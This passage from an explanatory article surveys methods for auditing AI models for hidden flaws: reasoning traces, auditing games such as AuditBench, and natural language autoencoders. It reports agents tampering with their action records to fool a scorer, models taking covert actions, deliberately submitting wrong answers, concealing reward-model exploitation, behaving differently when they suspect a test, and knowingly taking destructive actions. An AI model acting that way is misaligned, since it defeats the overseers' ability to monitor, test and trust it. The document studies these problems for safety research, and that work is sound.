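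The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The copies made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. One summary didn't make clear that an attacker had disguised a malicious change with a harmless description. The 97 out of 100 comes from labels that nobody had time to check in detail, so it's better to treat it as "nearly all".

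Even a perfect set of traces would show only the reasons the agents wrote down. It would not explain how training produced a model that finds those reasons sufficient. The investigation did not cover that question, and the investigators could not run experiments on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants root cause investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause.

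### Where reasoning traces mislead

Traces were useful here partly because the agents made little effort to disguise them. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, and tampered only with the record of their actions. A developer can't count on agents always leaving their reasoning undisguised.

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research of two older OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. The models' reasoning traces often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed those remarks, and fewer when the researchers added such remarks. So the text of a trace can influence what a model does next, and good behaviour in a test may depend on the model recognising that it is being tested.

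The same study found that words such as "marinade" and "watchers" appeared far too often and with unclear meanings. In one run a model listed all ten correct answers, then submitted five and changed two of them to wrong ones. The trace revealed this, though The Decoder's article treats the run as a sign that traces are unreliable. It is worse when the relevant reasoning is never written down. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that their newest models' reasoning is harder to monitor through the text the models write.

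### Auditing models whose secret is known

To learn how often a method of examining models works before relying on it, researchers run auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams that knew nothing about this objective then investigated. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

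The result fits the idea that access to the generator matters, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the teams' skill. It also doesn't show which kind of access helped, because the successful teams used several methods. One was searching the training data, which a company's customers would never see. People who know the answer can't replay the game, so later tests use AI agents as auditors.

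Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such study, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. Then they trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. This made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

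The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, depending on the run, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if one of them was right.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A second model writes many fragments of text for the target to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up many chats in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
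| A second model writes many opening words that the target's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. With the second of these, the auditor found the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers in 29 of 32 runs on the models with milder training. When the target had to write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor then tested how the target treated them.

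White-box tools, which use the model's internals, helped less. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made hardly any difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered success by more than 3 points on models with the stronger training. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into simpler features, as a crosscoder does. On a model trained to cheat on programming tests, it found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditors still asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as agents improve.

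Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would flag a harmless model. This matters because steering towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have. A real auditor also has no answer key to show which of ten guesses is right.

A planted behaviour may also differ from a natural one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar audit of models with planted clinical biases. Black-box auditing succeeded more often on models that talked more readily about their bias (a correlation of 0.79). Such an audit therefore partly measures how openly a model talks, and a model that developed a flaw in ordinary training might not talk about it at all. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that nobody knows whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

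### Reading a model's internal state

Anthropic has recently used a newer kind of white-box tool in its safety checks. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from an activation, the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one point in its computation. One copy of the model, V, turns the activation h into a description in ordinary English. Another copy, R, sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

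|h − R(V(h))|²

A description that leaves out something important makes the numbers harder to recover, so V has an incentive to include it.

Anthropic applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer was having an affair and was about to shut it down. It declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. According to The Decoder's article on these results, the description of its internal state included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This kind of unspoken recognition exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, while stated recognition stayed near zero in most. A clean record from such evaluations is weaker evidence than 3/n suggests, because the model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

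A system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a model, can now include findings about the model itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

The case for interpretability is strongest here. Better instructions may help when a model misbehaves by mistake, but if something in its activations marks the action as a transgression, a monitor could watch for that signal even when the model writes nothing about it. Checking the output can't provide this signal, which becomes more important as models do more of their reasoning silently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that auditing agents with their tool were better at investigating a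 deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The tool therefore did some of what had seemed to require the training data in the 2025 game.

Researchers can also test results like these without knowing the right answer in advance. If they think they have located the signal for "this is a test", they can strengthen or weaken it and see whether the model's behaviour changes, an approach that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes for automated agents. A change shows that the signal has an effect, but the label may still be inaccurate, since the signal might stand for something broader, such as "this is fiction".

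V's descriptions may contain false statements, because training checks only whether R can recover the numbers and doesn't penalize a false sentence unless it makes recovery harder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also points out that V, as a complete language model, can draw inferences that go beyond what the activation contains. In the blackmail test, any good reader might guess what V's description says, because the story is so contrived. For these reasons, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings by other means, such as varying the prompt.

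According to the same critique, the tool's endorsement is "sound exactly where it is least needed". Researchers can confirm a hidden objective that they planted themselves, but nobody has an independent record of what a released model believes or intends, which is what people most want to detect. Steering experiments only partly answer this objection.

The field's past disappointments are another reason for caution. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection. For practical uses such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods. *Understanding AI from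 the Inside* reports that activation oracles, a close relative of the new tool, brought no clear gains to auditing agents.

Companies also run most of these analyses on their own models, often with their own models as judges. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* argues that when most of the evaluators come from the same model family as the model being tested, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

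Both sides agree that these tools can find real problems, but nobody has measured how often they miss flaws that arise on their own. Although the proofs about tiny networks do give guarantees, they require a nearly complete understanding of the network, which nobody has for a language model. When an auditor reports a problem, other people can confirm it by changing the prompt, but an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no flaws.
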